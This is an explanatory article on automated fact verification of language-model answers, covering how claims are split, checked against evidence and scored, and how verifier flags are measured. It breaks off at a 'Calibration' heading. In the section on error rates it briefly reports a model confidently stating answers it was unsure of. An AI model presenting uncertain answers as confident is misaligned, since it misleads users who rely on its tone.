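# Automated fact verification of language model outputs with human review

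## What automated fact verification does and where people come in

Automated fact verification uses software to check the factual statements in a text against evidence and give a judgement on each one. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Researchers call these hallucinations, and verification software is one way to catch them before they do harm. Some systems act on the software's judgements automatically, while others pass some or all of them to a person for review.

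Suppose a voter in Michigan asks a chatbot how to register for a congressional election. The model drafts a five-sentence answer that includes a deadline. Before the answer is sent, a second program finds an earlier date on an election office's website, marks the deadline sentence as contradicted and passes the other four. Either a person or a rule written in advance must then determine what happens to the marked sentence. The company running the chatbot could delete it, show it with a warning, or hold the answer until an employee has compared the two dates. Claude made this kind of error for Michigan's 4th district, giving users a registration deadline that was too late, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the American broadcaster NPR.

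### The parts of a check

A claim is one statement in an answer that a person could judge true or false on its own. "Register by Monday at the town clerk's office" contains two claims, one about the date and one about the place, and either could be wrong while the other is right. The verifier is the software that compares a claim with evidence, which can be web pages, a database or a document the user supplied. The verdict is the label the verifier returns.

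A common set of verdicts is "supported", "contradicted" and "not enough evidence", though the labels vary. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of sentences written by the company's Gemini models, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported", "disputed" and a fifth label for sentences that need no source. When they calculated accuracy, they merged everything except "accurate" into "inaccurate". This simplifies scoring, but it treats a sentence for which nobody found evidence the same as one that the evidence refutes. The difference matters because evidence tends to be scarce on obscure subjects, where models also invent most. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models are more likely to fabricate information about concepts that are rarer in their training data.

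Many verifiers also return a confidence score, which expresses how likely the verdict is to be right. A verifier can therefore give a high score to the verdict that a claim is false. Jain and colleagues ran their verifier 50 times on each sentence, discarded any run with badly formatted output, and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. If all 50 runs are usable and 31 of them end in "accurate", the verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.62. Confidence scores are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the verdicts are right. For example, about 80 of 100 verdicts with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

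Verifiers make two kinds of mistakes. A false flag is a true claim that the verifier marks as wrong or unsupported, as when the chatbot's deadline is correct but the verifier has found a page from an earlier election. A missed error is a false claim that the verifier accepts, as when the chatbot and the page give the same outdated deadline.

### True of the world, or supported by a document

That last example depends on the difference between a claim being true and a particular document supporting it. Neither guarantees the other, and the distinction comes up throughout the subject.

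Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), researchers at Australia's national science agency, tested how people check facts that an AI system has extracted from articles. They counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the article. One article reported that leaving carrion out for predators had cut nest predation of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. If the article had misprinted the second figure, a model that copied it would still have passed, because the article supported the claim even though it was false. A model that added from its training that the capercaillie lives in northern forests would have failed if the article never mentioned forests, even though that is true.

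For extraction and summarising, the right test is whether the document supports the output, since the user asked what the document contains. But the Michigan voter needs the true deadline, and a document's support is only as reliable as the document. This is also true when a verifier searches the web, because it still compares text with text and has only chosen its documents from a larger pool. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The recurring faults in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* include outdated information given as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom given as if they applied everywhere. A verifier can find a web page that supports either kind of error.

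Even in experiments, what counts as true depends on careful human judgement. Jain and colleagues scored their verifier against labels from high-quality human raters, so a sentence counted as accurate if those raters had judged it accurate.

A language model can be good at answering from a supplied document but poor at recalling facts without search, or the reverse. A Google benchmark scores the two abilities separately. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results for models that have since been replaced. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on documents, at 69.6% and 69.0%, but on recall GPT-5 scored 55.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4%. A model's good score with a document is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate without one.

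### Filtering, flagging and routing

Once a verdict exists, an operator can use it in three ways, and they differ in who is left holding the verifier's mistakes.

Filtering means removing or rewriting a claim automatically because of its verdict. The voter would receive four sentences, or five if the one about the deadline were rewritten to be vaguer. Nobody has to spend time on the answer, but any remaining errors reach the reader, who has no way of noticing them. A missed error looks like the rest of the answer, and a false flag can remove a correct and perhaps important fact without the reader knowing it was there.

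Flagging leaves the claim in place and marks it as doubtful, for instance with a coloured underline, so the reader decides whether to trust it. This fits a wider shift in responsibility that Irons and colleagues describe. After well-publicised cases of misconduct involving AI tools in the legal sector, new policies there hold the person using the AI responsible for the accuracy of its answers, and research and healthcare have similar practices. Flags show that person which claims to check first, but they do not help with false claims that go unmarked. A reader who takes the absence of a flag for approval may be more likely to believe those claims than if there were no flags at all.

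Routing means accepting the verifier's verdict on some items and sending the others, usually those with low confidence scores, to a person. Errors can remain in both groups, sometimes unevenly. Jain and colleagues had people judge the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the verifier's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and accepted its verdicts on the other 1,638. Their accuracy figures imply that about 80 wrong judgements remained among the sentences people reviewed and about 125 among the rest. The reviewers can be held responsible for the 80, but the other 125 reach whoever relies on the result without human review, and only a better verifier or a different threshold would reduce them.

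### Reviewers and readers

The person checking may be a reviewer, whose task is to judge model output before anyone uses or counts it, or a reader, who only wants the answer. The reviewer has much more time to check. In the first Google DeepMind experiment, 475 paid participants without AI help judged about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, checking an eight-sentence answer takes 19 minutes. A reviewer can spend that long because judging is the job, but the Michigan voter used a chatbot partly to avoid spending that much time.

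Some people both want a model's output and must vouch for it, such as a scientist who uses an AI tool to fill a table with findings from published studies.

Anyone who sees a verdict can rely on it too much or too little. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, as when an employee deletes a correct deadline because the verifier marked it as contradicted. Under-reliance is not following the system when it is right, as when an employee dismisses a justified warning and leaves the wrong date in. Older research on automation uses the terms misuse and disuse for these errors.

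A person who agrees with a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake unaided, so agreement alone does not show over-reliance. Jain and colleagues therefore compared people with and without assistance on the sentences their verifier had got wrong. People with assistance did worse with some displays, so adding a person to the process does not automatically add a safeguard.

The hope is that people and AI together will be more accurate than either alone, which is called complementarity. In the same study, the verifier alone was right on 87.7% of sentences and the majority vote of unassisted people on 80.6%. Routing the low-confidence sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant gain over the verifier. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Jain and colleagues cite, found that teams of people and AI frequently do worse than one of the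 two working alone, so such a gain should not be taken for granted.

### From checking people to checking models

Fact-checking started with claims made by people. Journalists and charities such as Full Fact checked what politicians said and what circulated online, and computer scientists later tried to automate parts of the work. In 2018, James Thorne and colleagues released FEVER, which became a standard test for these systems. It contains about 185,000 claims based on Wikipedia, each labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Other researchers built tools for machine-written text, such as FactCC, which tests whether a summary is consistent with its source article. Methods for checking individual claims in long answers from language models emerged around 2023. FActScore (2023) breaks a passage into small facts and reports the share that a reference source supports. SelfCheckGPT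 (2023) checks whether several answers from the same model disagree, without using outside evidence. Irons and colleagues say that FActScore, FactCC and similar tools have had varied success. Human fact-checkers now check the models too. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and multiple models repeated misinformation even after the charity had published articles about it.

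### How often current models are wrong

No single error rate describes current models. The rate depends on how hard the questions are, whether the model can search the web, and whether errors are counted per claim or per answer.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best result on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult pure-recall questions that the testing firm revised in October 2026. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, which implies that the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The firm had removed questions that had become too easy, so the model should be more accurate in everyday use. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer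 correctly. Gemini gave a wrong answer to 4% of those and a partial answer or none to the rest.

Declining to answer is the main way for a model to give fewer incorrect answers, but it also leads to fewer correct ones. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and so gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

Language models can also get practical questions wrong. In October 2026 the consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven AI products on behalf of a nonprofit. Bot Mutiny reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about which day to vote. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the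 findings.

Web search reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. On HalluHard, a benchmark of difficult conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5. A model's tone is also a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

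In August 2025, OpenAI published error rates for ordinary use, based on real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing switched on. About 4.5% of the claims made by its GPT-5 reasoning model were wrong, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o, an older model. The GPT-5 model averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer, so it made roughly one wrong claim for every three answers. Most of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers.

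OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports about 60% fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the model it replaced in ChatGPT, on three sets of deliberately hard prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer again for GPT-6 Astra, on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. OpenAI cautions that neither result describes ordinary use. In the August tests, another language model with web access acted as the verifier and counted the errors, so its false flags and missed errors affect the published rates.

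## How a response is split into claims and checked

Most software for checking long answers splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, discards claims that nobody could check, looks for evidence, compares each remaining claim with the evidence, and combines the verdicts. Researchers call this procedure "decompose-then-verify". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) formally sets out the standard outline, in which a language model splits the answer, a search module fetches snippets for each claim, and a verifier labels the claim supported or not supported.

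A model might answer, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and taught at the University of Vienna." The last claim is false, since Curie taught in and near Paris, but the rest is true. Judging the sentence as a whole would mean either rejecting four correct facts or accepting the error.

### Splitting the sentence

The first step outputs a list:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
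2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
3. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics.
4. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in chemistry.
5. Marie Curie taught at the University of Vienna.

This way of splitting goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which divided chatbot-written biographies of 183 people into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of them mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. An answer's FActScore is the share of its facts that are supported, so the Curie answer scores 4/5, or 80%.

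Splitting has no natural end point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim per state, then note that the splitting could continue down to "California exists". Trivial claims like this inflate the score. Adding "Marie Curie won a prize", "Warsaw is a place" and three more trivial claims to the list would raise the Curie answer's score from 80% to 90%, although the answer itself would be the same. SAFE, a method that Google researchers published in 2024, produced such claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, report that it split a statement about Longwood House, a museum devoted to Napoleon, into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place.

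Splitting too little can let an unsupported assertion pass along with supported ones. If the Curie sentence stays whole, the evidence for Warsaw, 1867 and the two prizes may outweigh the lack of evidence for Vienna. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports this failure in a small model that judged compound claims in one pass. The model could accept all three assertions in a claim when the evidence strongly supported two and contradicted the third.

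Newer methods therefore adjust the size of a claim to suit the text. *MedSNIP* (2026), which covers medical answers, splits consumer advice finely, so "X can cause drowsiness, dizziness, and confusion" becomes three claims. For discussions of clinical cases, it keeps one claim per sentence by default, because a chain of causes loses its meaning when split. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) adjusts the splitting dynamically, on the grounds that a fixed rule works poorly when some sentences contain many more facts than others.

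The splitter is usually a language model, so its output also varies from run to run. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored the same responses twice with Song and colleagues' method, and fewer than half produced the same list of claims both times. Differences between methods are much larger. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test on answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, a method called DnD yielded 27,717 claims and VeriScore 7,420, so a score of 80% does not mean the same thing under both methods.

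A splitter can also change what a claim asserts. If the answer had given Curie's birth year as 1876, a language model trained on many texts with the correct date might write "1867" in the list, and the verifier would then approve a claim the answer never made. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes the same problem with the birth date of the actor Lanny Flaherty. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tries to prevent it by instructing the model to copy every claim as written, even an implausible or contradictory one. However, its prompt limits the list to four claims per sentence and ten per answer, so one of the five claims in the one-sentence Curie answer might go unchecked.

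With careful prompting, extracted claims rarely distort the original answer outright. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 extracted claims, of which one misstated the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson found more variation between methods, with about 99% of claims from VeriScore and from their own method, Claimify, following from the source text, compared with 96.6% for SAFE and 89.1% for DnD.

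### Keeping the context

Splitting a response can remove words that a claim needs to be searchable or true. If the Curie answer had continued "She also founded a research institute there", the splitter would need to replace "she" and "there" with names before a search could find anything useful. FActScore did not do this reliably. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim about "his notable film credits" with no indication of whose they were.

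An incomplete name can also lead a checker to the wrong evidence. "Curie won a Nobel Prize in chemistry" is true of both Marie Curie and her daughter, Irène Joliot-Curie. If the claim is about Marie, a page about Irène would appear to support it, and the verdict would be correct but based on evidence about the wrong person.

Dates, places and conditions are harder to handle than names. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. If the exclusion is dropped, a page that counts those departments would seem to contradict the figure. But a claim that includes every condition is false if only the year is wrong, so the correct population figure gets no credit.

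TriQua stores a core statement as subject, relation and object, with the conditions attached as separate labels. If an answer said that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1905, TriQua would record "Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in physics" with the label "time: 1905". The verifier could then mark the prize right and the date wrong, for a score of one out of two. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, this method brought scores somewhat closer to the scores people had assigned. With the largest Qwen model tested, the average gap was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore.

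Metropolitansky and Larson tested how often missing context changes a verdict. In their example, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, John Smith, supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search may find that Smith opposes regulation of something else, which could lead a checker to reject an accurate sentence. The researchers wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims across all four splitting methods, with either Google or Bing. Part of that difference may be noise, since each version had its own search and two searches can return different pages.

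These researchers' method, Claimify, puts inferred context in square brackets so that a person can see what the model added. If a sentence has more than one plausible reading and the surrounding text does not show which is meant, Claimify skips the sentence. This avoids checking a claim the answer may not have made, but any clear claims in the same sentence also go unchecked.

### Dropping what cannot be checked

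No evidence could prove a sentence like "Her life remains an inspiration to us all" right or wrong. FActScore and SAFE still split every sentence into claims, which worked tolerably for biographies but badly for advice, stories or opinions. VeriScore extracts only claims about an event or state that evidence could confirm or refute. The model sees each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns as it extracts claims. Three human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. VeriScore found 2.31 checkable claims per sentence in text that continued non-fiction books and 0.03 in short stories.

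But a strict filter also discards checkable claims. Metropolitansky and Larson, who designed Claimify, broke sentences into individual details and counted how many of the checkable ones each method captured. VeriScore captured 56.1%, SAFE 87.4% and Claimify 87.6%. SAFE left out only 26.2% of the uncheckable details, while Claimify left out 88.8%. A language model did the scoring, but Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of its judgements on whether a detail had been captured.

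Claimify filters first, then resolves ambiguity, then splits the text into claims, while VeriScore does all three steps in one prompt. In either design, a claim dropped at this stage is never checked. If the filter dropped the clause about Vienna, the Curie answer would score 100%.

### Finding evidence

Min and colleagues compared each biography with Wikipedia. SAFE replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, which offers more current information on a wider range of subjects (*HalluLens*, 2025). VeriScore uses the claim as the search query and collects up to ten results, keeping only the title, link and short snippet of each. In Song and colleagues' human study, the first result helped settle the claim 35.6% of the time and the tenth 13.3%.

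Almost any biography of Curie is enough to check claims 1 to 4, but claim 5 is harder. A search will return pages about her posts in Paris, and perhaps pages about radium research in Vienna that mention her, but hardly any page will state that she never taught at the University of Vienna, because nobody has had reason to write it.

False claims often lack evidence. Human annotators in the VeriScore study judged 320 claims against search results and found 176 supported, nine contradicted and most of the rest unresolved. Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and unresolved claims into one "unsupported" label. VeriScore therefore usually labels a claim unsupported because the search found too little evidence, and many such claims are true. When two annotators in Amatya and colleagues' audit agreed with each other, they agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

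The choice of source has a large effect on the results. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies by web search, then rechecked them against each person's Wikipedia article. The share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that gave long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Even within one source, checkers can miss evidence that is on another page. Min and colleagues describe a claim about Zamfir Arbore's work for a newspaper that annotators wrongly marked unsupported because the evidence was in Wikipedia's article on the newspaper, not the one on Arbore.

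Retrieved evidence can mislead, as an outdated voting page does. Pages also copy from one another, so ten results that agree may all repeat one mistake. If a website had taken the Vienna claim from an earlier chatbot answer, a search could find that page and the verifier would mark the claim supported. Min and colleagues found a related case in Wikipedia, where the text credited a film with several awards although a table listed only one. The Perplexity chatbot repeated the text's error, and a verifier that retrieved the same text would have accepted it.

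Later steps cannot recover evidence that the search missed. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes that a verifier can reject or reinstate the passages it receives but cannot add one that an earlier step failed to select.

### Comparing and giving a verdict

The verifier now has a claim and some text. VeriScore's rules are typical. A claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it and contradicts none. It counts as contradicted if the evidence contradicts at least one part. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, as it is when some sources support a part and others contradict it. For the Curie answer the output might look like this:

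| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | Biographies give Warsaw | Supported |
| Born in 1867 | Biographies give 7 November 1867 | Supported |
| Nobel Prize in physics | Prize records list her for 1903 | Supported |
| Nobel Prize in chemistry | Prize records list her for 1911 | Supported |
| Taught at the University of Vienna | Biographies describe posts in and near Paris, none in Vienna | Contradicted, or not enough evidence |

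Suppose a response claims that a famous scientist taught in Vienna, and the scientist's full biography mentions teaching only in Paris. The verdict depends on how the verifier treats the omission. Read literally, the biography doesn't rule out Vienna, so the verdict is "not enough evidence". A person would reason that a full biography of someone so famous would mention a post in Vienna, and would call the claim false. Of 30 Perplexity errors that Min and colleagues examined, seven became apparent only when the whole page was read, often because it lacked a fact it should have included. For an obscure person with a short article, the same reasoning would lead a verifier to mark some true claims as false.

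When the verifier is a language model, its instructions can affect the verdict as much as the evidence does. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 false claims, each misrepresenting a real scientific study. With the full study as evidence, GPT-5 labelled 32.5% of the claims incorrectly under a short prompt and 74.6% under a detailed one. Models also sometimes reached the correct verdict through different reasoning from an expert's, although much of that reasoning was valid. Some developers make the model choose its evidence before it judges a claim. For example, the Google DeepMind verifier that Jain and colleagues built selects quotations first and then rates each claim.

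### Combining the verdicts

A judgement on the whole Curie sentence requires combining its five verdicts. FActScore averages them, which gives 80% and treats all facts as equally important. A majority vote would label the sentence supported, four to one, and hide the error.

Under a stricter rule, a sentence is refuted if any claim in it is refuted, uncertain if none is refuted but at least one is uncertain, and supported only if every claim is supported. *CREDENCE* describes this rule in one place and a majority vote in another, and the two would label the Curie sentence differently. Under the strict rule, the Vienna claim makes the sentence either refuted or uncertain, depending on whether the verifier counted the claim's absence from the biographies as evidence against it.

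If a sentence passes only when every claim in it is supported, true sentences with more claims are more likely to be rejected. Suppose a verifier marks 95% of true claims as supported and its mistakes are independent of one another. It would pass a sentence with five true claims about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and wrongly reject nearly a quarter of such sentences. Liu and colleagues found that their system wrongly rejected more true statements than a verifier that read each statement whole, because one refuted part was enough to reject the statement.

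### Omissions and padding

Checking claims one by one cannot show what the answer left out. The Curie sentence omits radium and radioactivity, and no verdict in the table reflects this. An answer consisting only of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would score 100%.

SAFE and VeriScore address this with F1@K. Precision, P, is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Recall, R, is the number of supported claims divided by a target number, K, and capped at 1. F1@K combines them as 2PR/(P + R). With K set to 8, the Curie answer has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 4/8 and an F1@K of about 0.62. The measure rewards longer answers, but any eight supported claims, however minor, give full recall. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims among the models it compares, so the target depends on which models are included. Amatya and colleagues found that changing which models were compared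 moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build a list of facts that a good answer should contain. They retrieve documents on the question, extract facts from them, and have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5, once for relevance to the question and once for importance to the topic. Recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the facts on the list. Suppose the list for Curie gave a weight of 1 to each prize and to the discovery of radium, and 0.5 to her birthplace and her birth year. The example answer would cover a weight of 3 out of 4, for a recall of 75%.

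The older models tested did poorly on some kinds of questions. On one set of prompts, the evidence supported 33.4% of GPT-4o-mini's claims (its precision), but its answers covered only 7.2% of the expected facts. On another set, its coverage was slightly higher than its precision, so omission is not always the larger problem. The list of expected facts also comes from a search, so if the search misses a fact, leaving it out of an answer does not count as an omission.

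Padding can raise a response's score because VeriScore gives full credit to true claims that have nothing to do with the question. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, most models included such claims in roughly two-fifths of their biographies. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points. The language model that removed them was unreliable, since human annotators agreed with only 55% of its removals.

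### Does splitting improve the verdicts?

Experiments on splitting have had mixed results, although researchers adopted it because it seemed obviously helpful. In 2024, *QuanTemp* reported a 31.6% improvement from splitting when the claims involved numbers. Also in 2024, *MiniCheck* found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller models, at two to four times the cost. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking numerical claims into sub-questions made the verdicts worse, because some sub-questions led the model away from the point at issue.

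*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflict. The researchers split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each one. A language model then judged the original rumours under different conditions. The researchers scored its performance using F1, which here runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed labels against wrongly assigned ones.

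The model scored 0.564 on unsplit rumours. When it received the smaller claims with their correct labels and all the articles repeated after each claim, it scored 0.587, a difference that could be due to chance. When each claim came with its correct label and its own matched evidence, the score rose to 0.627. With matched evidence but no labels, the score fell to 0.549, below the result for unsplit rumours.

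In real use, a verifier assigns the labels, and some are wrong. With labels from a language model, the score was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated articles. A second labelling model was less accurate on the small claims but left 35% of them unverified, compared with 15.8% for the first. With matched evidence, its labels led to nearly the same final score, 0.584, which suggests that leaving a claim unverified does less damage than giving a wrong verdict. However, the second model identified only about 4% of the false claims.

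*The Warrant Gap* found that forcing claims into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how reduced accuracy, and that using free-form claims instead recovered most of the lost accuracy when the original claim was short.

Splitting now looks like a poor default for a short statement when the evidence is already at hand. Liu and colleagues tested several splitting methods on such statements, and a strong language model that read each statement whole did better overall than all of them. Splitting makes more sense for long answers, because they contain too many facts for one search and the user needs to know which of them is wrong. A verdict of "false" on the whole Curie sentence would be correct but would not show that the error is Vienna.

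### Kinds of verifier

The comparison step can use several kinds of software, which fail in different ways.

Small entailment models estimate whether one piece of text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. *CREDENCE* uses one with 8 billion parameters, and *MiniCheck* introduces others for checking answers against a supplied document. These models are fast and cheap to run, and they suit claims that a single passage settles, such as Curie's birthplace. They do not search for evidence, and they can make mistakes when the connection is indirect. Metropolitansky and Larson tested an off-the-shelf entailment model on whether extracted claims followed from their source. Its verdicts differed from the researchers' on 32 of 80 cases in one set-up and 12 in another, compared with five for a language model with a purpose-written prompt.

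A large language model with web search can rephrase a query, read several pages and combine the results. It has the best chance of catching the Vienna error because it can compare accounts of Curie's whole career. Outdated and copied pages can still mislead it. It is also less reliable on claims that no single page states, such as Song and colleagues' example that Germany is keeping its competitive edge in a changing world, which would take many documents to assess.

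SelfCheckGPT tests claims by checking whether repeated samples agree. If ten requests for Curie's biography produce Paris nine times and Vienna once, the software marks Vienna as doubtful. This catches guesses, which tend to vary, but misses any error that the model repeats each time. A model's answers can be consistent even when its accuracy is low. In Ghafoor and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict on every claim in all three runs under the detailed prompt, yet it labelled fewer than half of the false claims incorrect.

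Exact matching compares strings of characters. If the answer quotes Curie, the software can search her published writings for those words, and if it cites an article, the software can look up the title and authors in a catalogue. This catches invented quotations and references, but not a genuine quotation used misleadingly or a real article that does not support the claim. All 84 false claims in Ghafoor and colleagues' test cited real studies, so checking that the studies existed would not have caught any of them.

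Formal rule checking translates claims into arithmetic or logic and tests them against fixed conditions. Suppose the answer added that Curie won the physics prize in 1903 at the age of 31. Subtracting her birth year, 1867, from 1903 gives 36, or 35 before her birthday, so the age must be wrong if both years are right. The calculation is certain, but it depends on correct translation and inputs. The method also applies only where somebody has written a rule, and no arithmetic rule can test whether a physicist taught in Vienna.

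## Measuring the verifier and choosing a flagging threshold

A verifier's developers usually publish its score on a public benchmark, but an operator needs to know how often the verifier's flags are right on answers from the operator's own model. That depends on the model as well as the verifier, and the operator can measure it only by labelling a sample.

### What a flag is worth

Two figures describe a verifier's flags. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the verifier flags. (In F1@K, the same words describe an answer.)

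Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 5% are false. The verifier catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones, so it flags 40 of the 50 false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones. Only 40 of its 135 flags are right, a precision of 30%, and 10 errors remain among the 865 claims it passes. The results change a great deal if the model makes more or fewer errors:

| False claims in 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Errors among unflagged claims |
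|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 240 | 160 (67%) | 40 of 760 |
| 50 (5%) | 135 | 40 (30%) | 10 of 865 |
| 10 (1%) | 107 | 8 (7%) | 2 of 893 |

A better model therefore makes flags less trustworthy if the verifier stays the same. A flag from this verifier multiplies the odds that a claim is false by eight (80% divided by 10%), but if those odds were low enough before the flag, the claim is still probably true. After an upgrade from the first row to the second, the share of flags that are justified would fall from two in three to less than one in three. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) warn in *GauntletScore* that false flags waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker.

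Both of the higher error rates are realistic. OpenAI found that about 4.5% of GPT-5's claims in ordinary use were wrong. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that 27% of claims sampled from long AI-written research reports were unsupported, though they had deliberately picked important and risky claims.

When errors are rare, reducing false flags improves precision far more than raising recall does. If 5% of claims are false, perfect recall would raise precision only from 30% to 34%, while cutting the false-flag rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 81%.

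Plain accuracy is a poor guide here. The example verifier is right on 895 of the 1,000 claims, but a program that passed every claim would be right on 950. *The Future of Facts* (2026) likewise notes that if one claim in ten belongs to the rarer class, a useful verifier has to be more than 90% accurate. The problem also affects test sets made up mostly of false claims. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), answering "refuted" every time would score 66% on one set of 100 claims. Many benchmarks therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims passed and the share of false claims caught. The example verifier scores 85% on this measure, and the program that passes every claim scores 50%.

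### Drawing and labelling a sample

A simple random sample gives little information about recall. If 5% of claims are false, 200 random claims will include about 10 false ones. If the verifier catches eight of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Sampling flagged and unflagged claims separately, then weighting the results, is more efficient.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined by hand all 606 flags raised by a system that checks GPT-5.4's answers against European heart guidelines. A doctor confirmed the real errors. Of the flags, 284 (47%) pointed to a real error. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guideline and the verifier was wrong. Another 50 claims were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline. Labellers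 need a written rule for cases like these before they start, because the choice affects the precision they report.

For the unflagged claims, the researchers took 300 that the verifier had accepted and had a second model judge them again. It disputed 11. The doctor then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing any model's verdict. Three of the 11 were wrong, and two of the 89. Pooling the two groups would give an error rate of 5%, which is too high because the disputed claims are overrepresented. Weighting each group by its size gives

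(289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) ≈ 3.2%,

with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Across all 14,274 accepted claims, that implies about 452 missed errors. The verifier therefore flagged roughly 284 errors out of 736, a recall of 39%. The interval allows anything from 23% to 75%, so even a careful study of this size gives only a rough figure for recall.

An operator with the 1,000 claims above could label all 135 flagged claims and 200 of the others. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that labelling difficult benchmark items took about four minutes per example. At that pace, 335 claims would take each labeller about 22 hours.

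At least two people should label each claim independently, without seeing the verifier's verdict. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a third person to settle disagreements when labelling models' explanations of Chinese rumours. Seo and colleagues' annotators agreed on only 52.4% of cases in the first round. They rechecked disagreements that might have been slips and put the examples that remained debatable in a separate set. Separating these examples is better than forcing a label, because a verifier can't be scored on a claim that careful people read in two ways.

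Raw agreement can overstate how consistently two labellers judge claims. Two labellers who each mark a random 5% of claims as false will agree about 90% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If these two labellers agreed on 95% of claims, their kappa would be only about 0.47, which statisticians usually call moderate.

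### Calibration

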